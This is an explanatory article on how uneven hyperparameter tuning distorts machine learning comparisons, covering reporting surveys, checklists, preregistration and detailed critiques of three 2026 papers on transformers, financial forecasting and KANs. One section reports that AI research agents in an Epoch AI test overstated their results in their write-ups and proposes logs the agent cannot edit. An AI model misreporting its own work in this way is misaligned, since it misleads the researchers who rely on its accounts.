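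Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning epsilon removed SGD's advantage, but their best epsilon was 10¹¹, fifteen powers of ten above the largest value Bell and colleagues tried. The two results are consistent if epsilon matters only when it is very large. The map also compares the optimizers at equal learning rates, although their best rates differ, so the size of the region where SGD wins doesn't show which optimizer is better when each uses its own best rate.

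Bell and colleagues accept that the space is itself a choice, but argue that setting bounds is more principled than picking single points, and that a declared space shows critics what to add. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that adding many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) re-analysed one study in 3,072 ways, and only six reproduced all four of its original outcomes. In about a third of the variants, at least one of the statistical models couldn't be fitted. Those variants are poor evidence against the original study, so the figure of six in 3,072 overstates how fragile its results are.

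### How seldom researchers document their tuning

*Show Your Work* examined 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. None reported every item on the checklist.

Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, looked separately at what authors disclose about their own model and about its rivals. They reviewed 56 papers, published from 2019 to 2022, on networks that find faults in software:

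| Share of papers that | For the new model | For the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss tuning | 73% | 22% |
| Give the ranges searched | 25% | 6% |
| Give the best settings found | 7% | 0% |

Authors shared a working code repository for 36 of the papers, and only five of those repositories contained the tuning code. Some authors said they had run a grid search but published code with one fixed set of values. Mukhtar and colleagues note that missing documentation doesn't prove missing tuning. But tuning several baselines on several datasets can take weeks, and it would be odd for so many authors to do this without mentioning it. Uneven tuning is probably the better explanation for much of the gap.

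Newer counts from other fields suggest that the problem persists. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) examines how the papers behind 20 scientific benchmarks treated one of their baselines. Seven papers describe an explicit search, three tuned the baseline on validation data in some other way, and ten give only fixed settings. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) covers 168 papers on algorithms inspired by natural selection. Only 37% provided any code, data or similar material. Almost half reported statistical tests, but just 14% corrected for running several.

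### What checklists and preregistration catch

A checklist works best against forgetting, because an author who has to state the number of trials for each architecture may notice that one had 400 and the other 20. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack a completed checklist, according to the instructions reproduced in *Lost in the Request* (2026). Authors may still answer "No" to an item if they justify it, for example because error bars would need too much computing. Under another item, reproduced in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), authors should disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments did, for example on preliminary or failed experiments. That would reveal that unreported trials existed, but not their scores.

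Checklists are much less effective against false answers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who made up the results can tick every box. NeurIPS tried a language-model assistant in 2024, but it could only compare the answers with the paper's text, so it could check that a paper mentions error bars but not that they came from real runs. Reviewers don't always make even simple checks. Of the 41 repository links in Mukhtar and colleagues' papers, five led to missing or empty repositories.

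Preregistration means publishing the plan before running the experiment. For the invented comparison, the plan would fix the ranges, the rule for extending them, the number of trials, the matching rule and the main claim. Anyone could then see whether the researcher dropped a depth, moved a boundary or replaced "wins on average" with "wins above width 64". Preregistration can't reveal trials run before the plan was published, so researchers could run the sweep first and then register a plan that suits its results.

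Machine learning has little experience with preregistration; in 2022, Bell and colleagues still referred to "recent experiments" with it. They note that a registered plan normally commits the researcher to a single analysis and leaves all other reasonable choices untested. They suggest registering a multiverse analysis, which would fix the set of choices in advance but let the researcher explore within it. A sweep with a declared grid is a simple version of such an analysis.

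### Research agents and unreported trials

AI agents can now plan and run experiments on their own, including far more trials than a person would have patience for. If an agent tries 1,000 equally good variants of the polynomial network, the best score will on average lie 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A write-up that presents only the best-scoring variant would mislead readers even if every number in it were correct.

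Write-ups by AI agents can be wrong too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. The test covered only one human method, and overstating a result isn't the same as hiding trials, but it is still a good reason not to rely on an agent's own summary of a sweep.

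Complete reporting should be easier with agents than with people, because every trial is a program that a computer starts. The researcher can have the computing system record each run in a log that the agent can't edit, and publish the log with the paper. Li's dashcam study gives an exact total of 10,469 experiments by two agents, and few human teams could give such a count for their own work.

The baseline also needs a similar amount of search. Eimer and colleagues suggest comparing tuning methods against random search with 2, 4 or 10 times the resources, and the same comparison suits an agent that has tuned the polynomial network for a week. *Automating ML for Science* reports a related check, in which an automatic search tuned the hyperparameters of the original baselines but couldn't change their architecture or loss function. The search recovered only a small fraction of the agents'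 gains, so most of the improvement came from something other than ordinary tuning. The check doesn't correct for the number of designs an agent tried before it found a good one, so the researcher still needs the log and a test set that the agent has never used.

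## Judging a sweep in a published paper

Readers of a published comparison can seldom rerun it, but they can check much of it from its tables. Six questions, taken in order, cover the main risks:

1. What exactly do the researchers claim? "Lower error at equal size" and "a better architecture" need different evidence.
2. Which settings did they vary, and which did they fix?
3. Does any chosen value lie at the edge of its range?
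4. How many trials did each rival get, and who set its ranges?
5. How many seeds did they run, and at which settings?
6. What did they leave out, such as an obvious rival or a test score?

It also helps to check which architecture each fault puts at a disadvantage, because poor tuning of the winner can't explain its win. The three papers below, all from 2026, include enough detail to be checked, so their faults are easier to find than those of papers that publish less.

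### A reversal that three seeds made look certain

A transformer normally stacks layers that each have their own weights. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, tests a language model that reuses its weights instead. A fast block runs at each of 12 steps, and a slow block runs at every third step. Han mainly claims that this two-speed design beats "flat" repetition of a single block, and also claims that it can beat an ordinary four-layer transformer of about the same size (1.23 billion parameters against 1.28 billion).

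Han measures loss in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. A loss 0.2 nats lower means that the model typically gives the correct next word piece about 22% more probability, since e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. After 10,000 training steps, the results against the four-layer transformer were:

| Comparison | Learning rate, two-speed | Learning rate, transformer | Loss, two-speed | Loss, transformer | Winner's lead |
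|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0004 | Not given | 4.284 | 4.562 | Two-speed, 0.278 |
| Shared settings, three seeds | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 4.896 | 4.697 | Transformer, 0.199 |
| Best of eight configurations each, one seed | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 4.308 | 4.543 | Two-speed, 0.235 |

Han says the three-seed test used equal hyperparameters, but the learning rates differed and neither was the best for its network. In the later search, the transformer was 0.14 nats worse at a rate of 0.0001 than at its best rate, while the two-speed network was 0.61 nats worse at 0.00004. That 0.47-nat difference is more than enough to turn the transformer's lead of 0.235 into a deficit. The test looked decisive because scores hardly varied between seeds (standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.009), but running more seeds can't correct a badly chosen learning rate.

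The matched search is therefore better evidence. Han tried four learning rates and two warm-up lengths for each network and published all 16 losses. The transformer's best rate lies inside its range, while the two-speed network's best is the highest value tried. That fault hurts only the winner, whose loss might fall further at a higher rate. There may be little left to gain, though, since the original run scored about the same at 0.0004. (Another passage gives a formula that works out at 0.00004 for that run, but the network did far worse at that rate elsewhere.)

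The search used one seed. Han also varied the network's design settings one at a time, and the results include four more runs with the same listed settings as the winner. These four scored between 4.177 and 4.226. All five runs beat the transformer's best, which makes the single seed less worrying. But judging by the three-seed test, their spread of 0.13 nats is much too wide to come from seeds alone, so something Han didn't record probably changed between runs.

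The transformer's shape is a bigger concern. Han notes that modern language models have 32 to 96 layers, and this baseline has four, each 4,096 units wide. With layers half as wide, each would have about a quarter of the parameters, so the model could have at least 16 layers at about the same size. In the original comparison, even a two-layer transformer with 743 million parameters beat the four-layer one, 4.509 to 4.562. The two-speed network also took two to three times as long per training step, so the transformer could have trained for 20,000 to 30,000 steps in the same time.

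Han's main claim rests on a much larger gap. A flat network of matching size stalled at a loss of about 7.6, and Han suspects a structural ceiling, partly because three runs at a smaller size stalled at the same level. But Han ran the flat network only once at the matching size, and that run began at a loss of 139. Guessing evenly among the 50,257 word pieces would give a loss of 10.8, so the network's starting weights were badly scaled. A flat network with fewer than half as many parameters reached 6.4, more than a nat better, so faulty training seems a more likely cause than a structural ceiling.

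The evidence still supports the claim that the two-speed network reaches a lower loss than a four-layer transformer of equal size after 10,000 steps on one text collection, with eight trials each. The most useful addition would be the same eight-configuration search for the flat network, with its starting weights fixed, because the paper's main claim depends on that comparison. Han deserves credit for reporting the reversal in the abstract and for warning that the two-speed network may have had more tuning.

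### Five trials for each of nine architectures

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) compares how well nine architectures predict the prices of 12 assets (cryptocurrencies, currency pairs and share indices) up to 4 or 24 hours ahead. Only 270 of its 918 experiments are tuning trials, five per architecture for each asset class and horizon. The other 648 are final runs, which train each architecture on every asset and horizon with three seeds. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. PatchTST, a transformer that reads the series in short segments, came second overall.

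Saidd argues that a budget of five trials puts fairness ahead of peak performance. Saidd also argues that a long search on noisy prices may pick settings that suit only one market period. This overtuning is a real risk, but Schneider and colleagues found it severe in only about a tenth of the searches they analysed. Checking each configuration on several periods would guard against it better than stopping after five trials.

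Saidd also says that most of the architectures have comparable parameter counts, so none wins by being larger. Similar size doesn't make them equally easy to tune, though. The search covers eight settings for Autoformer and four for DLinear, a simple linear model, so five trials per model explore much less of Autoformer's range.

Finally, Saidd defends the design by pointing out that architecture accounts for 99.90% of the variation in error and the seed for 0.01%. The 99.90% comes largely from the LSTM's huge errors on assets with high prices, and it falls to 48% when Saidd puts every test on a common scale. More importantly, the calculation can't separate architecture from tuning. Each architecture uses a single frozen configuration in every test, so if five trials left the LSTM badly tuned, the calculation attributes the extra error to architecture.

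Equal budgets prevent one architecture from winning through extra attempts, but they don't ensure that any architecture gets a good configuration. Five random trials have a 41% chance of including a configuration from the best tenth of the range, and a 23% chance of including one from the best twentieth. Saidd used an Optuna search method that uses earlier scores to choose new settings, but Optuna draws settings at random until a given number of trials have finished. With only five trials, the search may have been entirely random.

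The searches probably overlapped too. Saidd started every one from the same seed, which would make the random draws for an architecture identical in every asset class. That would help explain why the searches on Bitcoin, the euro and the Dow Jones all ended with a DLinear averaging window of 21 for the shorter horizon, out of 25 possible values. If the draws were the same throughout, the 270 trials cover as few as 45 distinct configurations.

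The edge check is hardly possible here because many settings have only two allowed values, and PatchTST's width has only one. The table of chosen settings omits the learning rates, but Saidd has released the configuration files, so a reader could find the rates there with some effort.

Five trials can support a claim about the results of trying five settings in these ranges, but not fine distinctions between well-tuned networks. ModernTCN's average error is less than 1% below PatchTST's in every asset class, and 2% to 3.5% below that of iTransformer, which came third overall. Saidd accepts that more trials might change the order in the middle of the table, but the order of the top two seems just as uncertain.

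The conclusion that recurrent networks aren't competitive is weaker still. The LSTM's error at the short horizon was only 18% above ModernTCN's on the euro but 11 times as high on Bitcoin. Both leading networks rescale each input window by its own average and spread, which helps when prices move outside the range seen in training. Saidd describes no rescaling for the LSTM, so its absence may explain the failure better than recurrence does.

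The most important omission is a baseline that takes no training, which is to predict that the price will stay where it is. Suppose hourly price changes are independent, with standard deviation s. This forecast is then off by about s√k after k hours, and its root mean squared error over a horizon of h hours is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+2+\cdots+h}{h}} = s\sqrt{\frac{h+1}{2}}$$

Going from 4 hours to 24 multiplies the error by √(12.5/2.5) = √5, an increase of 124%. ModernTCN's error rose by 121% on Bitcoin and the euro, and by 122% on the Dow Jones. Across all the architectures, the forecasts got the direction of the next price change right 50.08% of the time. These results are what one would see if the best networks just repeated the last price, though they don't prove it. In that case, the ranking would mostly measure how closely each network had learned to copy its input.

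Adding the last-price forecast to the table would strengthen the paper more than a longer search would, and it would take almost no computing. Without that forecast, the paper shows only that, with five trials from these ranges, ModernTCN and PatchTST generally had lower errors than the other seven architectures on these 12 series. The work is careful within those limits. Saidd used identical data splits, kept the test data out of tuning, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found nearly the same ranking on the nine assets that weren't used in tuning.

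### A perceptron with 105 times as many parameters

The closest published case to the invented comparison comes from aerodynamics. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) compares a KAN with a perceptron and with a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points. The KAN has a learned Chebyshev polynomial on every connection and predicts the pressure at 597 points around a wing section from the airspeed and the angle of the wing. The data came from 98 simulated flight conditions, 39 for training, 20 for validation and 39 for testing.

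Jaraiz and colleagues tuned only the KAN themselves. Of 2,472 random configurations, 312 trained successfully, and most of the rest failed because of exploding corrections. A second, adaptive search added 311 successful trials and produced the final configuration. For the two models they compared it with, they reused settings from *Graph neural networks for the prediction of aircraft surface pressure distributions* (Hines and Bekemeyer, 2023), which used the same data. Those settings had been tuned, but Jaraiz and colleagues don't say how many trials that took.

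The resulting networks are very different in size. The KAN has two hidden layers of 25 units and 6,875 parameters, while the perceptron has 11 hidden layers of 256 units and 725,249. (Both totals fit one more layer of units than stated, so the two networks at least seem to count depth in the same way.) The verdict depends on whether the sizes match, and also on which data the score comes from:

| Perceptron's size | Scored on | KAN's mean squared error | Perceptron's mean squared error | Better |
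|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 times the KAN's | Validation | 0.0008 | About 0.001 | KAN |
| 105 times the KAN's | Test | 0.0012 | 0.00097 | Perceptron |
| Similar to the KAN's | Validation | 0.0008 | Similar, typically a bit higher | KAN, narrowly |
| Similar to the KAN's | Test | 0.0012 | Not reported | Unknown |

The KAN's lead on the validation data is partly luck, because it was chosen from hundreds of configurations by its score on those 20 conditions. Its error rose by half on the test data, while the large perceptron's barely changed. The size-matched comparison uses only validation data, so the KAN benefits from the same luck there. The small perceptrons also kept the large one's settings except for depth and width, and a learning rate tuned for 725,249 parameters may be a poor choice for 7,000. The KAN won only narrowly even though both faults favour it, so a retuned small perceptron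 could plausibly beat it on the test data.

Jaraiz and colleagues call the KAN marginally inferior to the large perceptron. The KAN's root mean squared error fits that description, at 11% higher, but its average absolute error was 61% higher. Squaring gives more weight to the few places where all the networks have large errors, such as shock waves, so the root mean squared error understates how much less accurate the KAN was elsewhere.

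They also say that the KAN trains faster, because its loss settled after about 50 passes through the data instead of 500. The KAN's batches were smaller, though, so each pass contained about three times as many weight updates, and its advantage in updates is threefold rather than tenfold. Each update should need far less arithmetic in so small a network, but only timings could show whether the KAN trains faster, and they give none.

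The KAN's sweep fails the edge check because its best polynomial degree was 4, the lowest tried. Degrees 2 and 3 might have done better and trained more reliably, so the large perceptron's win over the KAN is less certain than it looks.

Jaraiz and colleagues did well to report the failed trials and to retrain the KAN with 468 different seeds. Some of those seeds gave very poor results, while the perceptron stayed stable across hundreds of seeds. However, the test scores come from one final run of each network, so readers can't see how much the scores vary. The researchers also deserve credit for reporting that the new design came third, even though they had put most of their tuning into it.

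The results still support the claim that, on this wing section, a KAN came fairly close to the accuracy of a perceptron with 105 times as many parameters. Which is better at equal size remains open. That comparison would need a search over perceptrons of about 7,000 parameters, with as many trials as the KAN had, followed by several fresh runs of both winners on the test data.

### The three papers against the questions

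| Question | Han | Saidd | Jaraiz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | Two-speed reuse of weights beats flat reuse, and can beat a four-layer transformer | ModernTCN and PatchTST lead nine architectures | The KAN is slightly worse than a large perceptron but competitive at equal size |
| What was varied? | Learning rate and warm-up in the matched search; the transformer's shape stayed fixed | Learning rate, batch size and a few design settings, in narrow ranges | Eight settings for the KAN; only depth and width for the small perceptrons |
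| Is an optimum at an edge? | Yes, the winner's learning rate | Often, and the table omits the chosen learning rates | Yes, the KAN's degree |
| What was each rival's budget? | Eight trials for each of the two main networks; no matched search for the flat one | Five trials each per asset class and horizon | 2,472 random trials plus a second search for the KAN; borrowed settings for its rivals |
| How many seeds? | One in the matched search; three at poorer learning rates | Three for final runs, one for tuning | Hundreds on validation data; one final run each on test data |
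| What was left out? | A deeper transformer of equal size, and a tuned flat network | A last-price forecast | Test scores for perceptrons of the KAN's size |
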